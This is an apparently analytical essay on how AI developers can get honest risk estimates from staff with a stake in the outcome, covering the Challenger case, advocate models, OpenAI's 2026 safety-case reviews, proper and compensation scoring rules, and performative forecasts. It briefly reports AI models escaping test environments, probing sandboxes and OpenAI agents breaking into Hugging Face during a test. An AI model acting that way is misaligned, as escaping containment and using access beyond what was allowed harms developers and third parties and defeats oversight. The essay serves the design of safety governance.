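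Their field study in Pennsylvania is closer to what a risk estimator does. They asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were comparable to their own. Average salaries were $711 higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed. Deciding which past incidents are comparable to a possible containment breach leaves at least as much room for self-serving choices. A developer could apply the timing result by having people assess the evidence before they know whose training run it concerns, although in a small company they would often guess whose it was.

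### The Challenger estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

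Feynman found a similar spread for the main engines. NASA's management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 and the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The people with the most to lose from a high estimate tended to give the lowest ones, though so few estimates can't prove that their stake was the cause.

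Feynman suggested two explanations for management's figures. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figures because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Past success made sincere belief easier. NASA treated earlier safe returns with damaged seals as evidence of safety, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 risk of failure, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all succeed.

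The warning did reach people who could have acted on it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that a veto for the engineers would have prevented the launch. That seems right, provided the engineers themselves had held the veto, since Thiokol's management could in effect have blocked the launch and chose not to.

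### Setting advocates against each other

One remedy is to let people keep their stakes but put them on opposite sides. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), explain why two partisans may investigate more thoroughly than one neutral person. Suppose a manager can strengthen a model's safeguards, relax them or leave them alone. Looking for evidence in either direction takes one unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The manager can base investigators' rewards only on the final decision.

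A single investigator who looks in one direction changes the decision 30% of the time. Looking in both directions raises this to only 42%, because when both searches find evidence, it cancels out and the manager changes nothing, just as if the investigator had found nothing. The second search is therefore worth much less to the investigator than the first. To make both searches worthwhile, the manager must pay an average of 3.5 units for 2 units of effort. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would get one person to do both.

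When two advocates are each paid only if the decision goes their way, an advocate who searches wins 21% of the time and one who doesn't search never wins. Paying them 2 units in total, on average, is enough. The argument relies on evidence that the manager can recognise when they see it, such as a log of a model probing its sandbox. If the dispute is over whether a vague worry deserves 2% or 6%, the advocates are back to making claims the manager can't verify.

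Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied that case in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). Two experts who both know the truth advise a decision-maker one after the other, and neither can prove what they say. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. If they are biased in opposite directions, it always helps, and with a further round for rebuttal the decision-maker can learn the full truth. So having one training team review another's estimate may add very little. A safety team would be a better reviewer, but only if it knows about as much as the team it reviews.

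### Taking the estimate away from the team

The other remedy is to assign the estimate to people who don't gain or lose by it. They may know less than the team, and the table above shows roughly how much less they can know and still be more useful. A training team with a bias of 0.05 leaves management with a typical error of 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a frank outsider is more useful only if their typical error is smaller. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the team's report is worthless, and any outsider who knows anything is an improvement. The case for independence is therefore strongest where the team's stake is large, such as in a decision to halt a major training run.

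Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar trade-off for scientists outside AI companies. A catastrophe would harm them too, and they stand to gain much less than employees from going faster, but they know so much less that they struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards. Cotra wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, which would also make it harder for a company to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators.

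An outsider who depends on the training team for logs and explanations can also inherit the team's bias, because the team decides what to show first and what to call normal. Access like an employee's would reduce this problem. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

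### OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines

OpenAI has tried to combine both remedies. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

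*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜 (Bu), describes the procedure in the September guidelines. Once the safety case is ready, someone else looks for flaws in its argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a "dissent report". The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

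The dissent report and the reply resemble Krishna and Morgan's debate with rebuttal. The dissent's value depends heavily on who writes it, and Bu's Chinese phrase can mean either another member of the team or a member of another team. A colleague on the same training run would share the team's stake, and the theory gives little reason to expect much from such a dissenter. Someone from outside would be more useful, but the rules as Bu describes them attach consequences only to the leaders of the run, so a dissenter gains nothing by spending ten days on the report rather than an hour. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument suggests giving dissenters credit for objections that change the safety case. The lawsuit experiments suggest that the training team should also list the weaknesses of its own case, since doing so reduced the bias there.

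The vetoes give the most cautious leader the final say. That probably makes reckless runs less likely, but it can also make the training team's estimate less informative. In the yes-or-no example, the team could credibly report "under 5%" to a manager who wanted safeguards at risks of 3% or more. That report implies an average risk of 2.5%, so if one veto-holder insists on safeguards from 2%, the team gets them whatever it reports, and its estimate conveys nothing. Developers that add vetoes therefore have a greater need for a second source for the estimate. Vetoes may also go unused, since two of the three leaders Bu lists are responsible for research and each of the three may expect someone else to object.

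Accountability has the opposite effect. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes how senior leaders in charge of a training run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Suppose this raised the team's loss from a breach from 1,250 units to 2,000. The team would then want safeguards once the risk reached 5%, instead of 8%, and its estimate would become useful to the manager with the 3% threshold. Much depends on what the reviews reward. Leaders marked down for every incident have a reason to keep small ones quiet, and leaders praised for getting safety cases approved will learn to write persuasive ones. OpenAI's plan to keep tamper-proof records of what its models do in training should make incidents harder to hide.

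### What the dissenters stand to gain or lose

Safety staff have stakes too, and these conflict. They work for a company that gains from moving fast, but if a high estimate brings more compute for safeguards, their own team may get it. Many also have convictions about how fast AI development should go. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for slowing down, had 394 signatories at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. A strong belief that AI is dangerous may well be why someone took the job, and it doesn't make their estimate wrong, but it does mean that a manager can't treat the safety team as neutral. If the manager doesn't know which way the team leans, its estimates will be harder to interpret than those of an openly partisan team.

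Dissenters also risk their careers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company fired them. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They deny leaking to the press and say their work with outside experts followed the rules at the time. They also say the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and the firings may have had nothing to do with dissent. But someone about to write a dissent report will act on what they believe happened, so even justified dismissals can discourage dissent if the company explains them badly.

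Two OpenAI employees spoke up anyway, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They emailed top executives to warn about security months before the company's models escaped their test environments. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since resigned. He blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The two employees had apparently reported what they believed, so better incentives for estimators would not have helped. A veto for the head of safety might have helped, if that person had been willing to delay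 a release.

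## Proper scoring rules when the estimator has a stake

Under a scoring rule, a team states a probability and, at the end of the quarter, gains or loses according to how that probability compares with what happened. Dissent reports and vetoes instead set one opinion against another. Meteorologists began developing scoring rules in the 1950s to reward honest forecasts and to compare forecasters.

### Two rules that reward honesty

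A scoring formula that looks fair can pay a team to report no risk. Suppose a developer pays a team in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened. A team that believes there is a 6% chance of a breach and reports *r* can expect 0.06 × *r* + 0.94 × (1 − *r*), which is highest when *r* is zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a similar warning about this "linear score", which they say has intuitive appeal.

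A proper scoring rule rewards a forecast by its outcome in such a way that stating one's true belief gives the highest expected reward. If every other report gives strictly less, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *x* be 1 if a breach occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the squared error, (*r* − *x*)². A team that believes the probability is *p* then faces

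expected penalty = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The team can't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The team therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly, and misreporting raises that penalty by the square of the difference between *r* and *p*.

Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, proves the same result for the average of any quantity, so a developer could score an estimate of expected harm in dollars the same way. But no formula can reward an honest report of expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, unless the estimator also reports the value at risk. Value at risk is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%.

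The logarithmic rule is strictly proper too. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the team gave to what happened. A misreport raises the expected penalty by

*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

which is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The quadratic rule treats a move from 6% to 3% like a move from 56% to 53%. The logarithmic rule makes the first of those moves more than six times as costly, which suits a register full of small probabilities. But a team that reports 0% and then has a breach faces an infinite penalty, so a developer would have to forbid reports of exactly zero or cap the penalty.

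### The curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and they all have the same structure. Leonard Savage described it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. Apart from some technical exceptions, a rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function *G*, meaning a curve that bends upward like a hanging chain:

score if a breach occurs = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*)

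score if no breach occurs = *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*)

Here *G*′ is the slope of the curve. The two scores are the heights, at 1 and at 0, of the tangent to the curve at *r*. The team's expected score is the height of that tangent at its true belief, *p*. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the team does best by reporting *p*, which makes the tangent meet the curve at *p*.

Conversely, if honest reporting is always best under a scoring rule, the honest team's expected score is convex in its belief. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the team's belief. The honest team's expected score is the maximum of these lines at each belief, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

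The expected score a team loses by lying is the gap between the curve and the line at its true belief, so the loss depends on how sharply the curve bends between the belief and the report. For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which bends equally everywhere. For the logarithmic rule, *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which bends more than eight times as sharply at 3% as at 50%. Gneiting and Raftery also describe a result by Mark Schervish that a proper rule is in effect a bundle of small bets, one for each threshold at which somebody might need to make a decision. The quadratic rule gives every threshold from 0 to 100% the same weight, so if a developer's only threshold is 3%, most of the incentive the rule provides is for honesty about thresholds the developer doesn't use.

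### Outweighing a stake of 100 units

This assumes that the team cares only about its score. The training team also cares about the decision, because it would lose 100 of its 500 units of compute if it reported the 6% it believes, and none if it reported a figure under 3%. Suppose the developer uses the quadratic rule and deducts *k* times the squared error, in units of compute, from the team's later allocations.

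Reporting just under 3% raises the team's expected penalty by *k* × 0.03², or 0.0009*k*. The increase must be at least 100 units to deter the lie, so *k* must be about 111,000, which is over 200 times the team's entire compute.

With a penalty that large, a team that honestly reported 6% would lose 400 units in a quiet quarter and about 98,000 after a breach. The developer could soften this by refunding an amount that depends only on whether a breach occurred, since giving the same refund for every report wouldn't change which report is best. But it can't refund the difference between reports. Compared with an honest 6%, a report of 3% must still lose the team 300 fewer units in a quiet quarter and about 6,400 more after a breach, which is nearly 13 times everything the team has.

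Under the logarithmic rule, the same lie loses the team an expected 0.012*k* or so, so a *k* of about 8,300 is enough. This value can't be compared directly with the earlier one, because *k* measures different things in the two rules. With the logarithmic rule, a report of 3% gains the team about 260 units in a quiet quarter and loses it about 5,700 after a breach, so the amount at stake in a breach is only a tenth lower than under the other rule. Under any such rule, the lie has to lose the team at least 1,667 units in a breach to cancel a certain gain of 100, because a breach is only 6% likely.

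### Beliefs close to the threshold

Lying is much harder to deter when a team's true belief is closer to 3%. The gain from lying stays at 100 units, while the expected penalty for lying shrinks with the square of the distance between the true belief and the reported number. The table shows the *k* needed to deter a team from reporting just under 3%. The last column gives the developer's expected loss if the team lies anyway.

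| Team's true belief | *k* needed, quadratic rule | *k* needed, logarithmic rule | Developer's expected loss from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 1,900 | 233 units |
| 6% | 111,000 | 8,300 | 100 units |
| 4% | 1,000,000 | 64,000 | 33 units |
| 3.1% | 100,000,000 | 5,900,000 | 3 units |

Whatever finite penalty *k* the developer chooses, a team whose belief is above the 3% threshold but close enough to it will still gain by lying.

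The last column makes this less alarming. It assumes that the developer chose 3% because safeguards are just worth their cost at that level of risk. If safeguards cost 100 units and remove the risk entirely, a breach must then do about 3,333 units of harm (100 ÷ 0.03). At a true risk of 6%, skipping the safeguards saves 100 units but exposes the developer to 200 units of expected harm. At 3.1%, the expected harm is barely more than the saving. More generally, Boutilier points out that a decision-maker is indifferent at the boundary between two decisions, so misreports near it do little damage.

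This is reassuring only if the threshold is in the right place. If a developer picked 3% because it was a round number, but safeguards are worth having once the risk reaches 1%, the developer loses about 210 units when a team hides a 3.1% risk. The lies that are hardest to deter would then also cause large losses.

### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier's solution is to cancel the stake instead of outweighing it. A compensation rule starts with a proper scoring rule and subtracts whatever the estimator gains from the decision its report leads to. If the training team reports less than 3%, it keeps an extra 100 units of compute, and the developer subtracts 100 units from its score. If the team reports 3% or more, the developer subtracts nothing. The team is then equally well off under either decision, so only the proper scoring rule influences its report. In theory, *k* could then be 1 instead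 of 111,000.

Boutilier proves that nothing else will do. A reward that depends on the report and the outcome makes honesty best for every belief if and only if

reward = proper score − estimator's benefit from the resulting decision

The proof starts from the estimator's total payoff, which is the reward plus the benefit from the decision. If the reward has this form, the benefit cancels and the total is a proper score, so honesty is best. Conversely, if honesty is best at every belief, the total payoff is by definition a proper score, and subtracting the benefit gives the formula for the reward. A plain scoring rule, however large, leaves the benefit in the total, so no row of the table makes honesty best at every belief.

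Instead of deducting a flat 100 units for a low report, the developer could deduct 3,333 units only if a breach follows. A team that believes the risk is *p* would then expect to lose 3,333*p* by reporting low, which is more than the 100 units it would gain if *p* is above 3%, and only then. This fits the theorem, because the deduction is equivalent to a flat 100 units plus a bet that is fair at 3%. It also makes the team bear the harm that a breach would do to the developer. But the developer can't take 3,333 units from a team that has 500, whereas it can take a flat 100.

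The team doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, because the developer can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct the value of whatever decision it eventually makes. Hiding the threshold and using a plain scoring rule is a poor substitute for the deduction, since a team can still guess roughly where the threshold is and report a lower estimate when its belief seems to be just above it.

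Boutilier's model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. The mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect whether it rains, but safeguards may prevent the breach that would have shown that the team was right.

### Who pays for honesty

Under a flat charge for low reports, a team that honestly reports a 1% risk loses 100 units, so it would rather not report at all. Boutilier therefore adds two possible conditions. Weak participation requires that an honest estimator never expect the compensation itself to be negative. The stricter condition, strong participation, requires that an honest estimator end up at least as well off as it would under the decision it likes best, because otherwise it might stay silent and hope for that decision.

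For the training team, strong participation means that it ends up with the equivalent of 500 units whatever it reports. The developer therefore has to give 100 units to teams that report a high risk, rather than take units from teams that report a low one. Boutilier shows that this top-up uses the fewest units of any proper rule that satisfies strong participation. The top-up alone removes the reason to lie but gives no reason to tell the truth, because the team gets 500 units either way. The developer would have to add a small score to make honesty strictly better.

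In general, the top-up can be as large as the biggest gap between what any two decisions are worth to the estimator. How much the developer loses depends on the form of the top-up. If the developer gives compute, the 100 units for safeguards in effect come from another team, which does no harm to the estimate as long as that team doesn't supply it. If the developer gives bonuses worth 100 units, the safeguards and bonuses together cost it 200 units, so safeguards are worth having only when the risk reaches 6%.

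An employer can also require its staff to make forecasts even if they expect to lose by it, as Boutilier mentions in a footnote. An AI developer could do this, though people who can't refuse to give an estimate can still put very little work into it. Boutilier recommends consulting experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, whose stake is small, or whom the decision-maker can compel. The first two criteria favour having someone outside the training team make the estimate.

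### When the developer misjudges the stake

A compensation rule requires the developer to know what each decision is worth to the team. The 100 units of compute are easy to count, but the team may also care about a launch date, a promotion, a published result or its standing among colleagues, and some members may fear a breach. The developer can't reliably learn this by asking, because a team that expects compensation has an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

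Boutilier shows that if the developer can estimate the value of each decision to the team to within a range of width δ, the team can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit is 2δ because the developer might undervalue the decision that a lie would lead to by up to δ, and overvalue the decision that honesty would lead to by up to δ.

For example, suppose keeping all its compute is worth 480 to 520 units to the team, and losing some to safeguards leaves it with 380 to 420, so δ is 40. If the developer assumes 480 and 420, it deducts only 60 units. The true values could be 520 and 380, a stake of 140, so the team could gain up to 80 units by lying. Boutilier shows that the developer can halve this maximum gain to δ by choosing the same relative point in every range. With the midpoints, 500 and 400, it deducts 100 units, and the team can gain at most 40 by lying.

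The limit on how far the team will stray from the truth follows directly from the quadratic rule. A lie costs the team *k*(*r* − *p*)² and gains it at most 2δ. It is worth telling only if the cost is no greater than the gain, so

distance between report and belief ≤ √(2δ/*k*)

or √(δ/*k*) if the developer uses midpoints. To keep misreports within one percentage point when δ is 40, the developer needs a *k* of 400,000 even with midpoints. With no compensation at all, it would need 1,000,000. A rough idea of the stake therefore helps much less than the theorem might suggest. If the developer knew each value to within a single unit, a *k* of 10,000 would do, but that is still 20 times the team's compute.

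Boutilier also states a more favourable limit, which shrinks in proportion to δ rather than to its square root. The printed condition for this limit requires the expected loss in score from a lie to be at least some fixed multiple of the lie's size. The quadratic rule fails this for small lies, because its expected loss is proportional to the square of the lie's size. No proper rule can satisfy the condition for every belief, since the curve *G* would need a sharp corner at every point. The condition is probably missing a square. The square-root limit, which Boutilier proves separately for smoothly curved rules, is the one to use.

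Only lies that cross the threshold change a decision, so a developer can at least concentrate its incentives near the threshold. Boutilier suggests doing this with a curve that bends sharply near it and gently elsewhere. The team then has little reason to distinguish 20% from 25% when both are far from the threshold, which may matter if other people use the register for other purposes.

### Estimators who dislike risk

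So far the team has cared only about its average payoff. Most people would accept a lower average to avoid a gamble, and this changes what they report. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. A quadratic rule pays the analyst up to 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 whatever happens, so a sufficiently cautious analyst reports 50%.

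In a risk register, where almost every probability is far below 50%, caution of this kind pushes estimates up, and raising the penalty to overcome the stake can make them worse. Suppose a team would give up 62 units to avoid a coin toss between losing 100 units and losing nothing, and has the same attitude to risk however much compute it has. If it had no stake in the decision and faced a quadratic penalty with a *k* of 100, it would do best to report a risk it believed was 6% as about 12%. Doubling *k* would raise the report to about 18%, and the *k* of 111,000 that was meant to deter the training team from lying would raise it to almost 50%.

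The bias could offset a team's wish to understate the risk, but only by luck, and it would add to a safety team's wish to overstate it. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, studied in theory and in an experiment how reported beliefs change when payments increase, when forecasters have a financial stake in the event they are predicting, and when they can hedge. They found "complex distortions" and doubted whether proper scoring rules can recover true beliefs in general. A stake in the event differs from a stake in the decision, but staff at AI developers may well have both. For instance, an employee whose shares would fall after a breach could use the score as insurance, reporting a higher risk so as to lose less on the score if a breach occurs.

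If the developer knows exactly how risk-averse the estimator is, it can correct for that risk aversion. Liu and Saona describe all the proper rules for people whose risk aversion is constant and known. In effect, the developer sets payments so that the satisfaction they bring, rather than the money, follows an ordinary proper rule. But risk aversion varies from person to person, and the developer can't easily measure it.

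Liu and Saona also found that, apart from rules that ignore the report, essentially only one kind of rule works for every degree of caution at once. It pays a larger fixed amount if the outcome that the estimator called more likely occurs and a smaller one if it doesn't. Such a rule can reveal only whether the estimator thinks the probability is above or below one half, so it can't distinguish 2% from 6% when those are the disputed figures in a register.

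Lotteries avoid this problem. The developer offers a fixed prize, and a better score raises the estimator's chance of winning it. Cautious and reckless people both prefer a higher chance of the same prize, so both do best by reporting honestly if they have no other stake. But a lottery makes such a stake no easier to outweigh. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 3% instead of 6% lowers the chance of winning by only 0.09 percentage points, so for a team that maximizes expected value, the prize would again have to be worth about 111,000 units.

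Liu and Saona looked for the rule that gives an estimator the strongest reason to do research that takes effort when the developer can't pay more than a fixed maximum. The best rule divides reports into two groups, above and below what everyone believed at the start, and pays the same for every report within a group. If everyone starts at 3%, the team has the strongest reason to find out whether the true figure is higher or lower, but no reason to report 6% rather than 4%. A developer with a single threshold at 3% might accept that, but one that wants exact figures would have to settle for a weaker incentive to investigate.

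### Contests for the best forecaster

Few organisations pay people according to proper scores. More often they give a prize, a title or a promotion to whoever scored best, which undoes the incentive to be honest. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. By reporting above 90%, the first forecaster would raise their chance of winning, by their own estimate, to 80%.

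When a danger is rare, the contest for the best score pushes reports towards zero. Suppose an analyst at an AI developer believes there is a 6% chance of a breach and knows that a colleague will report 4%. Honestly reporting 6% wins only if the breach occurs, while reporting 3% wins if it doesn't, which the analyst thinks is 94% likely. This happens even if neither analyst has a stake in the training run. A company that promoted its top-scoring risk forecasters after a few quiet years would tend to promote the people who had reported the lowest risks.

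Forecasters in real contests do choose their entries to win. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, holds one every year on predicting the results of an American college basketball tournament. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, described modelling his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searching for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

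Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but there are infinitely many probabilities to report, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their remedy is another lottery, in which each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The organiser then raises or lowers that chance by 1/*n* times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. This makes honesty strictly best, whatever the others report.

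But the prize goes almost at random. If the true risk is 6%, an analyst who reports 6% beats a colleague who reports 4% only 50.02% of the time. Under mild conditions, no honest contest between two forecasters on a single event can improve these odds without sometimes favouring the less accurate one. The logarithmic rule distinguishes small probabilities better, but its scores have no lower limit, and Witkowski and colleagues show that honest contests of this kind can't rank people by such a score.

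In a second version, the organiser runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize, but only if the events are independent. The entries in an AI developer's register often aren't, since a single flaw in a test environment could let several models escape at once. Twenty entries that depend on the same flaw provide little more evidence about who forecasts well than one entry would.

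A developer might also want to compare teams that face different risks, since a good score means less on an easy question than on a hard one. Weather forecasters usually do this with a skill score, which measures how much of the possible improvement over a simple baseline the forecaster achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the quadratic rule, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so skill scores too work best for people who make many forecasts about unrelated events.

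## Risks that are rare, or that the estimate itself prevents

A scoring rule compares an estimate with what happened. For serious breaches, that comparison is seldom useful, because most quarters pass without a breach whatever the risk, and because a high estimate leads the developer to add safeguards that prevent one. Enough data would eventually overcome the rarity, but if the developer safeguards every model that a team reports as risky, the data won't show what those models would have done without safeguards.

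### Years without a breach

Suppose one team has a 6% risk of a serious breach each quarter and another has a 2% risk. Over 20 quarters, the first team has a 29% chance of no breach (0.94 to the 20th power) and the second has a 67% chance. The safer team is therefore only 2.3 times as likely to go five years without a breach.

| Quarters without a breach | Chance if the risk is 2% | Chance if the risk is 6% | Evidence in favour of 2% |
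|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 78% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 67% | 29% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 40 | 45% | 8% | 5.3 to 1 |
| 72 | 23% | 1% | 20 to 1 |

One team would take 18 years to reach the last row. Twelve teams would take a year and a half, but only if their risks were similar and independent. A single breach is weak evidence that the risk is the higher one. The chance of exactly one breach in 20 quarters is 37% if the risk is 6% and 27% if it is the lower figure, so seeing one favours 6% by only 1.4 to 1.

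If a team correctly believes that the risk of a breach is 6% a quarter but reports 2%, there is a 29% chance that no breach occurs in five years and the team gets a better score than one that honestly reported 6%. The record is almost useless for rarer events, because 20 quarters without one are likely whether the quarterly risk is 0.3% (94% likely) or 0.1% (98% likely).

The worst events also destroy the reward for predicting them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee who estimates the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and gets paid only after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee earns the most by reporting zero. A team estimating the chance that its model will ruin the company has the same incentive.

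### Outcomes that nobody sees

Under the 3% policy, a team that reports a 6% risk gets safeguards. Suppose these reduce the risk to 1%. If the team must record a single probability of a breach in the register, no figure it gives will be correct. Any figure of 3% or more brings safeguards and makes the risk 1%, while any lower figure leaves it at 6%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem with Covid-19, where a forecast of rising cases leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down. Boutilier's compensation rule doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes the decision doesn't affect the predicted event.

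Teams should instead enter two figures in the register, the risk with safeguards and the risk without them. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts like these always have a correct answer if the estimate affects the outcome only through the decision about safeguards. If an alarming estimate also makes engineers more careful, that care can lower the risk and make the figures wrong.

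A developer choosing between two options will see only the outcome of the one it takes. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly best. Suppose two experts agree about the option the decision-maker will take but disagree about the one it will reject. Nobody will test the rejected option, so any given report has the same expected score for both experts. The same report must then be best for both, even though they believe different things.

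An expert can also gain by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy and pays experts for improving on the current forecasts. Those forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and owes the expert nothing, because the expert hasn't changed the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Economist Robin Hanson had proposed decision markets of roughly this kind in 1999, with all bets on the options not taken cancelled.

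A penalty large enough to stop a risk team from hiding risks can also give it a reason to exaggerate them, because the team does better when the developer chooses whatever is easiest to predict. An honest team's expected quadratic penalty is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it falls as the risk becomes smaller. Suppose a team believes the risk is 1% without safeguards and 0.2% with them, and faces the penalty rate of 111,000 that was needed to outweigh a 100-unit stake. If it reports honestly, the developer adds no safeguards and the team's expected penalty is about 1,100 units. If it claims that the risk without safeguards is 3%, the developer adds them and can then test only the 0.2% figure. The expected penalty falls to about 220 units, so the team is about 780 units better off even after giving up 100 units of compute.

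A team that understates its risk keeps working without safeguards, so later events can show that its estimate was too low. When a team overstates the unprotected risk, safeguards are added and nobody learns what would have happened without them. The decision's effect on what can be observed is therefore a bigger problem for estimates from a safety team that wants a larger budget than for those from a training team that wants to keep its compute.

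Boeken and colleagues offer a partial fix. The developer estimates how much of the penalty was unavoidable, given how unpredictable the outcome was, and subtracts it. The team then has no reason to prefer predictable options. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast for each option that occurs, so it suits repeated trials better than quarterly breaches. The team also neither gains nor loses by lying about the untested figure, so even a tiny stake in the decision would be enough to give it a reason to lie.

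### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore the incentive by giving every option some nonzero probability of being chosen and dividing the score by that probability. Suppose the developer leaves a high-risk model unprotected in a random 5% of quarters. In those quarters, the score for the team's estimate of the unprotected risk is multiplied by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the estimate matters as much on average as if the developer tested it every quarter. They compare this to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question per exam. Students have reason to prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the rarely chosen ones carry more weight.

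Experts don't need to know in advance how likely each option is to be chosen, but they do have to trust that no option has zero probability, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. The decision-maker must therefore sometimes take an option that it believes is bad. If it does so only rarely, the small probabilities lead to wildly varying rewards and large worst-case losses, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) warn in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. At the penalty rate of 111,000, a team that honestly reported 6%, went unprotected by chance and then had a breach would owe nearly two million units before any refund. Randomising also makes unprotected breaches even rarer. With a 5% chance of going unprotected and a 6% chance of a breach if it does, a team would have an unprotected breach about once in 83 years.

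For catastrophic risks this remedy is unacceptable. A developer that thought a model had a 6% chance of helping someone cause mass deaths would have to release it without safeguards one time in 20 to keep its forecasters honest. The victims wouldn't have agreed to this, and nobody could compensate them afterwards. Such a release would probably also break the developer's own safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow. The developer couldn't bluff for long either, because the incentive would disappear once staff realized that no responsible company would go through with it.

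A developer can still randomise when every option is acceptable. It could choose by lot between two monitoring systems that both meet its standard, or decide at random which low-risk experiments get an extra layer of protection. It could also run a model without its usual safeguards in a sealed environment with fake credentials and nothing valuable to attack. That would test a forecast of the model's behaviour in the sealed environment, which may differ from its behaviour elsewhere. The environment would also have to stay sealed, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while taking a test.

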